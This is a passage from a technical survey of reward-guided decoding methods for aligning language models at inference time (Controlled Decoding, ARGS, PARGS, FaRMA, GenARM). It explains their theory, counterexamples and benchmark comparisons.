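As a check, Mudgal and colleagues used each model to pick the preferred response in 1,500 human comparisons from the training set and 1,500 from the test set.

| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE scorer | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q scorer | 62.4% | 63.1% |

The expected reward of a complete response is its actual reward, so on these complete responses a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model's 70.9%. The scorers beat guessing by only about three fifths as much as the reward model did. Since they didn't have to predict how a response would continue, this gap comes from their training. Their predictions for short prefixes are probably worse.

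Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. A change of domain may also have contributed, since the scorers were trained on replies to Reddit conversations and tested on pairs from another dataset.

Noise may also explain why blocks worked better than tokens. One token usually changes the expected reward very little, so the scorer's error can easily be larger than the difference between candidates. Candidate blocks can differ more from one another. This fits the finding that shorter blocks generally gave worse trade-offs, though none longer than 32 tokens were tested. Token-by-token steering did work for response length, which the scorers could learn more easily.

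### How small errors add up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise in the value estimate can do more damage as responses get longer. In one example, the base model picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each step, and a response succeeds if it contains no *c*. The correct sampler should pick *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimate of exp(soft value/β) is correct except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time.

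This bias is hard to notice over 100 tokens. The total variation distance between the biased and correct distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give any event, is then about 0.19. Over 10,000 tokens it is about 0.98, so the distributions hardly overlap. At β = 0.1, an error of less than 0.01 in the soft value is enough to cause this bias, because the rule divides the score by β before taking the exponential.

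Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up in this way if the estimates are *consistent*, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward. A scorer trained by regression need not be consistent. CD-Q's loss pushes each prediction towards the average of the next ones, but consistency in this sense applies to the exponentials, exp(soft value/β), not to the expected values.

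The sampler VGB is designed for inconsistent estimates and can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it makes no change with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a token, with weight equal to the base model's probability times the estimate for the new prefix, or removes the last token, with weight equal to the estimate for the current prefix. Later estimates can therefore reveal a bad token that was added earlier, and the sampler can go back and remove it. If the rewards for complete responses are exact and the estimates are within a constant factor of the true values, the finished responses come as close to the optimum as desired. For a response of H tokens, the number of steps grows roughly as H³, or H² with a simple change, whereas ordinary sampling takes H steps.

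The tests of VGB are small. One used strings of 32 brackets and gave VGB and Controlled Decoding's blockwise selection the same number of queries to the base model. No setting of blockwise selection beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. In another test, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote Python test cases. VGB's output lengths were closer to the correct distribution than the ordinary sampler's, but the other measures barely differed.

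### Better training for the scorer

Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ changes what the scorer learns. It predicts the whole distribution of final rewards under the base model, from which the sampler can calculate the soft value. For a task where an answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), the scorer only has to output the probability q that the base model will reach a right answer from sv. The exact rule is then

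π*(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · (1 − q + q · exp(1/β))

The distribution of rewards does not depend on β, so one trained scorer works for every β.

Q♯ also changes the training data. A scorer trained only on the base model's responses can be inaccurate on the prefixes that steering produces. In Q♯, the steered sampler therefore generates the beginning of each training response and the base model finishes it. This trains the scorer on relevant prefixes while keeping the final rewards tied to the base model's completions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Q♯ was more accurate than Controlled Decoding at a lower KL divergence. In a path-finding test on small graphs, Controlled Decoding did about as well as Q♯, so the theoretical flaw does not always hurt performance.

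Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, kept the squared error but sampled four responses per prompt, then retrained the scorer on responses it had steered. They compared this with CD-FUDGE's training method and with Value Augmented Sampling, a related method from 2024. All the scorers guided Llama 3 models with a blockwise search that keeps several partial responses. The table gives the average reward. The unsteered model scored 3.2 on summaries.

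| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE's method | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, first round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, with retraining | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Retraining helped much more on dialogue than on summaries. GPT-4, as an independent judge, preferred the retrained method's dialogue responses to the unsteered model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for CD-FUDGE and 72.5% for DPO. With 300 test dialogues, the lead over CD-FUDGE is probably real, but the lead over DPO could be chance.

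After retraining, the scorer predicts the final reward if steering continues, which addresses the flaw in Theorem 2.1. Its training target leaves out the KL penalty on the remaining tokens, so the scorer still doesn't predict the soft value.

### Longer blocks and the cost of scoring tokens

The advantage of blocks over tokens has held up on newer models. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on 2.5 million solutions to math problems. The scorer classified each prefix by whether the solution would end up correct, incorrect or unfinished, rather than regressing on a reward. They tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on one competition, and 4,096 worked best. That is 128 times the longest block Mudgal and colleagues tried, though these solutions averaged more than 11,000 tokens.

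With a budget of 256 solutions per problem, blockwise search raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average accuracy on four competitions to 45.7%. Taking the most common final answer gave 39.7%, and weighting the votes by the scorer's ratings of complete solutions gave 43.2%. Weighted voting therefore achieved more than half of blockwise search's gain over unweighted voting without guiding the generation.

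Scoring long blocks also adds little computation. Wang and colleagues put the scorer's share at well under 1%, because it runs only at the end of each block or response. Steering every token takes much more computation if the scorer has to read each candidate separately. A scorer can instead score the whole vocabulary in one pass, but *MAVIS* (2025) raises the concern that this is much harder to learn from limited data. A common compromise, which *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also adopts, is to score only the base model's top k candidates, as FUDGE did.

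## ARGS, PARGS and FaRMA: reward models applied to unfinished responses

Controlled Decoding needs a scorer trained on the base model's own responses. A simpler approach is to apply an ordinary reward model, the kind PPO already requires, directly to the unfinished response. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) did this with some success. However, the usual training does not determine how a reward model scores an unfinished response. Two later methods, PARGS and FaRMA, keep the guided sampling but train the reward model differently.

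### ARGS: scoring a prefix as if it were finished

ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. At each step, it takes the k tokens that the base model ranks highest, appends each one to the prefix, and runs the reward model on each of the k resulting texts. The score of candidate v after prefix s is

score(v) = log π_base(v|s) + w · r(sv)

Here r(sv) is the reward model's output for the prompt and the response up to and including v, and w is the weight of the reward. The greedy version of ARGS picks the token with the highest score. The stochastic version samples each token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, this is the next-token rule with β = 1/w, restricted to k candidates.

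The reward model's score r(sv) covers the whole prefix, including the new token v. Subtracting the old prefix's score, r(s), doesn't affect the sampler because r(s) is the same for every candidate, so r(sv) − r(s) can be treated as the token-level reward. Over a complete response, these differences add up to the response-level reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. ARGS therefore splits the response-level reward into token-level rewards, and the split depends entirely on how the reward model scores unfinished text.

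Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS mainly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Their base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred replies. The reward model started from the same weights and ranked 74.6% of validation pairs correctly. With w = 1.5, k = 10 and replies of up to 128 tokens, greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding.

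That percentage is hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every reward would change it. The same reward model also steered and scored the responses, so any of its errors that ARGS exploited would count as an improvement. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64% of the comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54% of those with top-k sampling. These figures include ties, so ARGS may have won fewer than half of the comparisons with top-k sampling.

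ARGS also did at least as well as fine-tuning in a smaller test. With OPT-1.3B, a base model from 2022, and a dataset of preferences between forum replies, its average reward was 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. Here too, the scores came from the same reward model that ARGS used to guide decoding.

In the main experiment, the average reward rose as w increased, up to a point, and then fell, which suggests that the prefix scores were unreliable. This can't happen at the response-level optimum, where lowering β never lowers the expected reward. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high w favours short-term rewards over the quality of the whole response.

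### Why the scores of prefixes are arbitrary

The first theorem in Rashid and colleagues' critique of token-level guidance is that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can give an unfinished prefix any score.

We can show this by giving every unfinished prefix an arbitrary score and defining each token's reward as the change in score when that token is added. The last token's reward is the response-level reward minus the score of the last unfinished prefix. The token-level rewards add up to the original response-level reward whatever scores we chose, so the loss on complete responses stays the same.

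In the two-step example with tokens a and b, the loss determines the rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb up to a constant, but it does not constrain the scores of the one-token prefixes a and b. A reward model that scores these prefixes 100 and 0 fits the preferences as well as one that scores both 0. At β = 1, ARGS would almost always choose a as the first token under the first reward model, but only half the time under the second.

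The theorem covers only what the loss determines. A trained network may score prefixes better than the loss alone requires, because it uses the same weights for prefixes and complete responses, and a prefix that stops at the end of a sentence looks much like a short complete response. Experiments are needed to show how much of what the network learns from complete responses carries over to prefixes.

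Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They cut ten pairs to a quarter of their length, ten to half and ten to three quarters, and left ten whole. Two people then chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising. An ordinary reward model scored the same summary higher in 80% of the whole pairs, but in 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, from shortest to longest, which is no better than guessing. These percentages are very rough, because there were only ten pairs of each length and the researchers dropped the ties. People may also find it hard to judge a quarter of a summary.

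When Xu and colleagues used ARGS as a baseline for GenARM, they had to lower its reward weight for longer responses. On HH-RLHF, where replies stopped at 128 tokens, they kept the original weight of 1.5. The same weight produced gibberish on AlpacaEval 2, whose 805 prompts call for longer answers. They chose 0.4, the largest weight they found that avoided this, which raises β from 0.67 to 2.5. They suspect that the reward model's errors on prefixes matter more in longer responses, and they observed that the text often degenerated as it grew longer. However, the AlpacaEval 2 test also used a different reward model. If its scores were more spread out, the same weight would have steered generation more strongly, so response length may explain only part of the change.

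### PARGS: training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They call the method *Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling*, or PARGS. For a preferred response y_w, a rejected response y_l and a prefix length i, the loss is

loss_i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of y_w) − r(first i tokens of y_l))

Each prefix gets the label of its complete response. If people preferred response A to response B, the reward model is trained to score the first 20 tokens of A higher than the first 20 tokens of B, although nobody compared those prefixes.

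Using every prefix of every response would take a lot of compute, so Rashid and colleagues sampled a random subset. On Reddit summaries, the average reward was 1.64 when the set of prefixes was as large as the original dataset and 2.32 when it was one and a half times as large. Larger sets did not clearly increase the reward further.

The inherited labels are often wrong for individual pairs. A response that goes wrong only in its last sentence has perfectly good prefixes, but PARGS labels them all as losers. Over many pairs, the errors partly average out. Rashid and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes p and q satisfy

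σ(r(p) − r(q)) = the probability that a response beginning with p is preferred to one beginning with q

The probability refers to the responses in the preference data. The result also holds only if a single set of scores can fit all these probabilities at once, which isn't always possible. For example, p might usually beat q, q usually beat a third prefix, and that prefix usually beat p.

In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, Rashid (2026) tested whether inheriting labels is reasonable. He cut rejected summaries at 25% or 50% of their length and had the base model complete each one three times. A reward model scored the preferred summary above all three completions 62% of the time after the 25% cut and 60% after the 50% cut. If the four summaries were equally good on average, this would happen only 25% of the time, so the labels do carry information. Still,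 in about two cases out of five, the beginning of a rejected summary led to at least one completion that scored as high as the preferred summary or higher. Rashid also did not cut the preferred summaries, so the test did not compare two prefixes directly.

### A ratio of two policies

PARGS samples with the next-token rule, using r(sv) as the score. Training on prefixes makes these scores meaningful, but Rashid and colleagues show that the rule still does not produce the response-level optimum. They describe what it produces as a ratio of two distributions.

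Suppose every response ended after exactly i tokens and the reward model's score for those i tokens were its final reward. The optimum for this shortened problem would be

π_i(y₁ … y_i | x) = π_base(y₁ … y_i | x) exp(r(y₁ … y_i)/β) / Z_i(x)

There is one such distribution for every length. Now take a prefix s of i − 1 tokens and divide the probability of sv under π_i by the probability of s under π_{i−1}:

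π_i(sv|x) / π_{i−1}(s|x) = π_base(v|s) exp((r(sv) − r(s))/β) · Z_{i−1}(x) / Z_i(x)

Neither r(s) nor the two normalisers depend on v. The ratio is therefore proportional to π_base(v|s) exp(r(sv)/β), which is the next-token rule.

The numerator and denominator come from the optima of two different problems, not from the same distribution as in an ordinary conditional probability. Because the denominator doesn't depend on the candidate token, an equivalent statement of the theorem without the ratio is that the rule draws each token exactly as the optimum would if the response were going to end with that token.

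In the two-step example, the optimum for one-token responses starts with the token "a" 60% of the time, whereas the optimum for two-token responses starts with it 35% of the time. The rule takes the first token from the one-token optimum and the second from the two-token optimum. The proof doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained, so the same description applies to ARGS. PARGS improves the scores but leaves out the same lookahead term.

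Rashid and colleagues argue that none of the distributions π_i is necessarily better than the others, because they only correspond to different lengths. But the distribution over complete responses is the relevant one for the whole-response objective, since the user receives only a complete response. Their stronger argument is that sampling exactly from that distribution is infeasible, while the rule takes one step per token.

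### How much training on prefixes helped

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on three tasks, using models that were already old or small when the paper appeared in 2024. GPT-2 Large generated summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, Llama 2 7B generated responses to HH-RLHF dialogues, and Zephyr 7B answered general instructions from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored the outputs. The table gives the average reward over 100 samples, with standard errors. Best-of-N used N = 10.

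| Method | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, unsteered | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-N | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
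| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

On summaries, PARGS did about as well as PPO and clearly better than ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of ARGS 73% of the time. On dialogue, PARGS scored only 0.09 higher than ARGS, about half a standard error. In a paired significance test on dialogue, PARGS was significantly better than unsteered sampling, but not significantly better than ARGS or Controlled Decoding. Best-of-N did far better than PARGS and ARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback.

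ARGS decodes greedily in this table, so the fairest comparison is with greedy PARGS. The rest of PARGS's improvement on summaries came from sampling. On dialogue, greedy PARGS and ARGS scored the same, so training on prefixes made no measurable difference.

PARGS shares the weakness at high reward weights. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, the average reward rose from −0.02 at β = 2 to 3.88 at β = 0.5, then fell to 2.65 at β = 0.4.

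The English-to-German translation experiment used a more objective measure, the BLEU score, which counts overlaps with a reference translation. The score fell from 31.7 to 29.4 with ARGS and rose to 33.2 with greedy PARGS. The reported uncertainties are about 3.5 points, so either change could be due to chance.

The amount of computation PARGS adds depends on the size of the reward model relative to the language model. With ten reward calls per token, Rashid and colleagues estimate that steering adds 47% to the computation of Llama 2 7B, whose reward model was about 20 times smaller, and 430% to that of GPT-2 Large. Best-of-10 adds 900% regardless of the models' sizes.

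### A counterexample to PARGS

In a follow-up paper, Rashid and colleagues pointed out that PARGS can score a prefix of the best response lower than a prefix of a worse one, because its scores depend on how often a prefix appears in winning and losing responses.

Their example has four responses and three comparisons. The best response beats a second response, which beats each of two poor ones. The best response and the two poor ones begin with the same prefix p. The second response begins with a different prefix q of the same length.

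At that length, p won one of its three comparisons with q. PARGS therefore learns σ(r(p) − r(q)) = 1/3, so r(p) is lower than r(q) by log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 1, the next-token rule halves the odds of p relative to q, although only p can lead to the best response.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the base model would continue p. If it nearly always continued with one of the poor responses, a low score for p could be right under a strong KL penalty. But PARGS takes the frequencies of continuations from the preference data, and the base model may continue p quite differently.

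### FaRMA: the value of the best continuation

FaRMA, short for *Faster Reward Model for Alignment*, scores a prefix by the reward of the best complete response that begins with it. Write M(s) for this maximum. For a complete response, M is the response-level reward. For an unfinished one,

M(s) = max_v M(sv)

Searching all the continuations directly would be infeasible. Rashid and colleagues instead train a model to satisfy this equation one token at a time. They alternate between two losses:

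preference loss = −log σ(M(x, y_w) − M(x, y_l))

consistency loss = ½ [M(s) − max_v M(sv)]²

The preference loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses, and it determines the rewards at the end of each response. The consistency loss uses prefixes of the preferred responses and requires no labels. It passes information from later tokens back to earlier ones, like the bootstrapping in CD-Q. CD-Q averages over the base model's next tokens, but FaRMA takes the maximum, so training it doesn't require running the base model.

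Computing the maximum requires the reward model to score every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA therefore uses a language model architecture, which processes the prefix once and outputs one number for each possible next token. During generation, the sampler adds these numbers, divided by β, to the base model's log probabilities.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix can score higher than a prefix of the best response. This rules out the mistake in the PARGS example. In practice, the consistency loss has two weaknesses. Most tokens in the vocabulary never follow a given prefix in the training data, and neither loss trains their scores directly, so those tokens can still get the arbitrary scores described in the first theorem. The maximum in the consistency loss is also likely to select a token whose score is too high by mistake. Noise causes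 the same problem when Controlled Decoding selects the best of several blocks.

### Speed and quality

On Reddit summaries, FaRMA took an average of 2.99 seconds per response, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier token-level guidance. Most of the difference comes from the number of calls to the reward model. ARGS made about 60 calls to the base model and 597 to the reward model per summary, whereas FaRMA made about 53 calls to each.

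The size of this advantage depends on the implementation. A graphics processor can score ten candidates in parallel, so ten times as many calls don't necessarily take ten times as long. Xu and colleagues measured 7.74 seconds for ARGS to generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size. GenARM, which scores the whole vocabulary in one call, took 7.28 seconds. Khanov and colleagues reported that ARGS took only 1.9 times as long as ordinary greedy decoding with a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

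To test quality, Rashid and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B for summaries and Pythia 2.8B for dialogue. The table's rewards are averages over 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies, with standard errors, and its times are for the whole set. CARDS, a 2024 method, generates a response in short segments and keeps a segment only if the reward is high enough.

| Method | Summaries | Time | Dialogue | Time |
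|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 min | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 min |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 min | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 min |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 min | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 min |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 min | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 min |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 min | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 min |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 min | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 min |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 min | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 min |
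| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 min | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 min |

FaRMA matched DPO and PPO on summaries and had a fairly clear lead over ARGS. On dialogue, it led PARGS by about one standard error, and only its speed advantage is certain. With a reward model half the size of the base model, FaRMA scored 1.41 on dialogue, the same as ARGS, and took 3 minutes.

CARDS can reach higher rewards than FaRMA if it runs longer. With a stricter threshold, it scored 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on dialogue in 50 minutes. But its replies to the same dialogue prompt were nearly identical, while FaRMA's varied more than those of the unsteered model.

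The table also weakens the case for PARGS. Its lead over ARGS on summaries was 0.79 in the earlier experiment but only 0.10 in this one, well within the error. The two experiments used different base models, reward models and samples, so it is unclear which difference reduced the lead.

### Mean, soft and maximum values

Rashid and colleagues give a second counterexample, this one to using expected values, as Controlled Decoding does. A risky prefix leads to a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, while a safe prefix always leads to a reward of 4. The risky prefix has an expected value of 0, so Controlled Decoding ranks the safe one higher, even though the best response begins with the risky one. FaRMA gives the risky prefix a score of 6 and ranks it above the safe one.

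They conclude that the value of a prefix should not depend on the base model. The base model is what one is trying to improve, so they see no sense in judging a prefix by how that model would continue it.

The soft value is the exact score for the KL-penalised objective, so it provides a test of this claim. For the risky prefix it is

V = β log(½ exp(6/β) + ½ exp(−6/β))

This equals 5.31 at β = 1 and 1.70 at β = 10, while the soft value of the safe prefix is 4 at any β. The optimum therefore favours the risky prefix at β = 1 and the safe one at β = 10, switching at a β of just under 3.

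The following table shows the results when the base model is equally likely to choose either prefix and one further token decides between rewards of 6 and −6. All three methods get that last token right because they score complete responses by their actual rewards. Without steering, the whole-response objective is 2.

| β | Score | Risky prefix | Chance of choosing it | Whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
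| 1 | Mean | 0 | 2% | 3.42 |
| 1 | Soft value | 5.31 | 79% | 4.85 |
| 1 | Maximum | 6 | 88% | 4.82 |
| 10 | Mean | 0 | 40% | 2.88 |
| 10 | Soft value | 1.70 | 44% | 2.92 |
| 10 | Maximum | 6 | 55% | 2.69 |

The soft value moves from the maximum towards the mean as β grows. The maximum is nearly as good as the soft value at β = 1, where the mean is much worse, but the mean is the better approximation at β = 10. Whether a given β is small depends on how widely the rewards vary.

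FaRMA's claim is therefore right if the only goal is to maximise reward. With a KL penalty, the objective also depends on the base model, so the value of a prefix has to include the penalty for steering towards a good ending. If the base model would produce the best ending with probability p, the maximum can exceed the soft value by up to β log(1/p). In the example, p is one half and the excess at β = 1 is 0.69.

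The excess can be much larger when the good ending is rare. Suppose the risky prefix leads to a reward of 6 once in a million times and −6 otherwise. Its soft value at β = 1 is −5.85, so the exact sampler would choose it about once in 19,000 times. The maximum is still 6, so a perfectly trained FaRMA would choose it 88% of the time. FaRMA's sampler includes the base model's probability for the next token, but its score doesn't account for how unlikely the later tokens are.

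A response can recover from almost any opening. For example, it can begin with a wrong answer, then apologise and give the right one. The exact maximum would therefore be nearly the same for most prefixes and give the sampler little guidance. FaRMA's results suggest that its learned scores do distinguish between prefixes, perhaps because the training data contain few such recoveries.

A practical benefit of leaving out the base model is that FaRMA's target stays the same for any base model with the same vocabulary. A scorer trained to predict the expected value or the soft value can become inaccurate when someone replaces the base model.

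## GenARM: a language model trained to supply token rewards

FaRMA adds a second loss to training so that unfinished responses get meaningful scores. GenARM (Xu and colleagues, released October 2024, published at ICLR 2025) keeps the ordinary preference loss and uses a language model's log probabilities as token-level rewards. Xu and colleagues call this model an *autoregressive reward model*. Later methods such as PARM (2025) and UniARM (2026) use the same form.

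### A reward made of log probabilities

Write π_r for the reward model's next-token distribution. The reward of a complete response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁|s₁) + log π_r(y₂|s₂) + … + log π_r(y_T|s_T) = log π_r(y|x)

The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and only its last layer differs from an ordinary reward model's. In a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the autoregressive model had about 2% more parameters than the ordinary one and took 4% longer to train (12,162 seconds instead of 11,722).

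The probabilities at each prefix sum to one, so raising the reward of one candidate lowers the reward of the others. This constraint removes the freedom that made ARGS's prefix scores arbitrary. If the rewards of all complete responses are known up to a constant, they determine a distribution over those responses, which has only one set of next-token probabilities. However, the data contain comparisons of only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the remaining rewards depend on how the network generalises.

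Xu and colleagues show how a reward model trained for harmlessness scores a harmless and a harmful answer to a prompt asking for an effective way to deal with people who disagree. The model gives high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in the harmless answer and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in the harmful one. This example illustrates the idea, but it covers only one selected prompt and doesn't measure how often the rewards fall on the right tokens.

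### The preference loss and the missing reference model

The training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss with a scale factor β_r:

loss = −log σ(β_r log π_r(y_w|x) − β_r log π_r(y_l|x))

The scale is needed because the log probabilities of whole responses are large. At β_r = 0.05, the value in the main experiment, a predicted preference of 73% corresponds to a difference of 20 between the two log probabilities. The reward model assigns the preferred response e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the probability of the other. Over 100 tokens, the difference of 20 averages only 0.2 per token.

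DPO's loss looks similar but contains a *reference model* π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model before training:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

For two responses of equal length, GenARM's loss is the same as DPO's loss with a reference model that gives every token the same probability. Xu and colleagues point out that GenARM's training therefore doesn't involve any particular base model, so one reward model can steer several. DPO trains a model relative to a specific reference model, although the log ratios between the two can also steer another base model.

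Dropping the reference model changes the reward differences at the start of training. In DPO, the trained model and the reference are identical at first, so every pair begins with a reward difference of zero. GenARM's reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, so it initially gives higher rewards to text that is likely under that model. It also favours short responses, because each extra token adds a negative log probability to the total. Suppose the average log probability per token is −1.5, and the preferred response has 120 tokens while the rejected one has 100. The preferred response's log probability then starts 30 lower, which makes its reward 1.5 lower at β_r = 0.05, and training has to make up the difference.

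The two losses nevertheless lead to the same target distribution. If people's preferences follow a reward r and training is perfect, GenARM learns π_r(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)/β_r), and DPO learns π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Multiplying GenARM's π_r by the base model's probability gives DPO's distribution if β = β_r and the base model is the reference. The DPO model is an ordinary language model, so it samples from its own distribution exactly, one token at a time, whereas GenARM combines two models at every token, which only approximates the product over complete responses.

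### The sampling rule and its strength

GenARM samples each token from

π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · π_r(v|s)^(1/β)

This is the next-token rule with log π_r as the token-level reward. Both models score the whole vocabulary at once, so each new token takes one forward pass per model. The rule multiplies the two probabilities, so either model can nearly rule out a token. *TARo* (2026) writes GenARM's rule as a weighted sum of the two distributions, which would require only one model to support a token. *TARo*'s own method combines logits, which corresponds to the product.

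In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues set β = 1. This looks like a strong KL penalty, but it applies to log π_r, whereas the reward that training fits to the preferences is β_r log π_r. Rewriting the exponent in terms of the fitted reward gives

log π_r(v|s) / β = (β_r log π_r(v|s)) / (β_r · β)

The KL weight in units of the fitted reward is therefore β_r · β = 0.05 · 1 = 0.05. At the response-level optimum, a reward that is higher by 1 than another response's multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e²⁰. Xu and colleagues trained the DPO model in the same experiment with β = 0.1, so GenARM's target distribution had half the KL weight of DPO's.

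Another reason the steering may be stronger than it looks is that π_r probably still resembles the base model, with some tokens raised and others lowered. Xu and colleagues started from the base model's weights and trained for one pass over the data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The product π_base · π_r therefore roughly squares the base model's probabilities. If the base model gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring and rescaling gives 78%, 20% and 2%, before any preference has an effect. Sampling the base model at a temperature of one half would sharpen the distribution in the same way. Using the base model itself as π_r would show how much of GenARM's effect comes from this sharpening, but the published comparison has no such control.

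### Every reward is a log probability

Xu and colleagues' proof that every response-level reward is equivalent to a log probability is short. Take any reward r and any β_r > 0, and define

π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β_r) / S(x), with S(x) = Σ_z exp(r(x, z)/β_r)

where the sum runs over all complete responses z. These values are positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. Taking logs and multiplying by β_r gives

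β_r log π_r(y|x) = r(x, y) − β_r log S(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to r. Any distribution over complete responses is a product of next-token probabilities, and a sufficiently flexible language model can represent these probabilities.

The distribution is also unique. If π₁ and π₂ both give rewards equivalent to r, then π₂(y|x) = c(x) · π₁(y|x) for some factor c(x) that doesn't depend on the response y. Summing over all responses gives c(x) = 1, so π₁ = π₂.

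The proof requires S(x) to be finite. If responses can be arbitrarily long and their rewards don't fall with length, the sum diverges and no such distribution exists. Samplers already cap the length, which keeps the sum finite.

The theorem concerns only the response-level optimum, which the next-token rule missed in the two-step example. The rule would be exact if π_r were proportional to (π*/π_base)^β at each prefix. That π_r depends on the base model, but the preference loss doesn't include the base model, so training with that loss does not target it.

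### What a token's log probability measures

The proof also gives a formula for the reward of a single token. For any prefix s, define

U(s) = β_r log Σ exp(r(x, y)/β_r)

where the sum runs over all complete responses y that begin with s. The probability of v after s under π_r is the total weight of the responses that begin with sv, divided by the total weight of those that begin with s. So

β_r log π_r(v|s) = U(sv) − U(s)

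Exact sampling requires V(sv) − V(s), the difference in soft value. V weights each continuation by its probability under the base model, while U weights all continuations equally. For responses of a fixed length, the differences in V and U would agree if β were 1 and the base model picked every token uniformly, but real base models are far from uniform.

The same distinction applies to Xu and colleagues' interpretation of log π_r as an *advantage function*, for which they cite earlier work on learning from preferences. An advantage function measures how good a token is compared with the alternatives, including its effect on all later rewards. This interpretation implies that GenARM's token rewards already contain the lookahead that the rule needs, but it does not settle whether they do.

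The interpretation is correct, but the advantage belongs to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a different problem in which the sampler receives the reward plus a bonus for varied choices and has no base model to stay close to. The optimal sampler for that problem is π_r itself, so a token's advantage is calculated as if π_r will write the rest of the response, whereas in GenARM the steered base model writes it.

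In the two-step example with tokens a and b, including the KL penalty for steering the base model reverses the order of the candidates. The maximum-entropy advantage is −0.51 for starting with a and −0.92 for starting with b, so a ranks higher. With the penalty, the advantage is −0.36 for a and 0.26 for b, so b ranks higher.

### The test against DPO and other guided decoding

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM in the setting Khanov and colleagues had used for ARGS, with the same LLaMA-7B base model and the HH-RLHF data. They compared it with ARGS, DPO, Transfer-Q and CARDS, the segment-by-segment method from the FaRMA experiments. Each method replied to 300 test prompts in at most 128 tokens, and GPT-4 scored the replies in pairs, from 1 to 10.

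*Transfer-Q* (2024) chooses each token from 10 candidates by having a model continue the response after each one and scoring the results with an ordinary reward model. Finishing every response would be too slow, so the implementation adds only 20 tokens after each candidate. The reward model therefore still scores unfinished text, as in ARGS.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Lose | Wins plus half of ties |
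|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 69.2% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 57.3% |
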